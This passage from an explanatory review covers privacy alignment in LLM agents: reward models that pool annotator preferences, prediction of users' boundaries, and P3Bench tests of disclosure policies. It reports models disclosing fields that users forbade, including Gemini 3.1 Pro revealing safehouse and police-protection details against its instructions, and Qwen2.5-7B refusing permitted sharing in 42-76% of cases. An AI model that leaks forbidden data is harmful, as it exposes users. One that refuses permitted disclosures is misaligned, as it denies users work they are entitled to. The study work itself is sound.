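The halfway message has the highest average reward, but it leaves each user 2.5 worse off than the message they would have chosen. More annotators with the same two opinions would not help. The reward model in PrivacyAlign has a similar problem, because strong opposite preferences of +2 and −2 average to 0, the same target as two ties. The judge receives both explanations but still has to return a single score.

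Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a single pooled reward can hide legitimate disagreement. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 78% of leaks, so a pooled reward may still work well in many cases. It also gives an agent a starting point with a new user.

Guo and colleagues compared predictions from a user's own history with the average answers of other people in the same context. GPT-5.4's prediction was closer to the user's boundary in 67.9% of cases and further from it in 28.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the personal predictions because each average came from only a few people and was usually a fraction. If 60% of others accept a version, their average is 0.4 away from a user's "yes", while a prediction of "yes" would be exactly right.

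### Obeying a limit once it is known

An agent may know a user's boundary and still not respect it. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) tested this in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* with a benchmark called P3Bench. They told models exactly which of 26 fields in a user's profile they could disclose. The strictest of the four policies allowed only the user's name, and the others also allowed contact details, health information or preferences such as favourite foods.

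In the most revealing cases, the task would justify sharing a field but the user has forbidden it. Here, Gemma3-4B gave the same kind of response as it did without the policy 74.28% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B 51.25% of the time. These figures include cases where the model refused both with and without the policy, so they aren't leak rates. Of all the requests it should have refused, Qwen2.5-7B answered 2–7%, depending on the policy, while Gemma3-4B answered 35–41%. Qwen2.5-7B's main error was refusing to share what the user had allowed, which it did in 42–76% of such cases.

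Kim and colleagues reduced these errors by adjusting a few *attention heads*, the components that let a model draw on other parts of its input. Under the strictest policy, this cut Gemma3-4B's wrongful answers from 34.9% to 9.8% without making it refuse more permitted requests.

They tested only three small, older models. Larger models may follow such policies better, but they can still fail. In one PrivacyAlign scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed details of a safehouse and police protection even though its instructions were to give only a high-level reason for someone's absence.

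Developers can keep a whole field, such as a phone number, private by removing it before the data reaches the model. This kind of filter can't easily enforce a boundary like those in CIDER. For example, a user may let an assistant mention an illness but not describe it. Whether a message respects that limit depends on its wording, so the model has to apply the limit as it writes.
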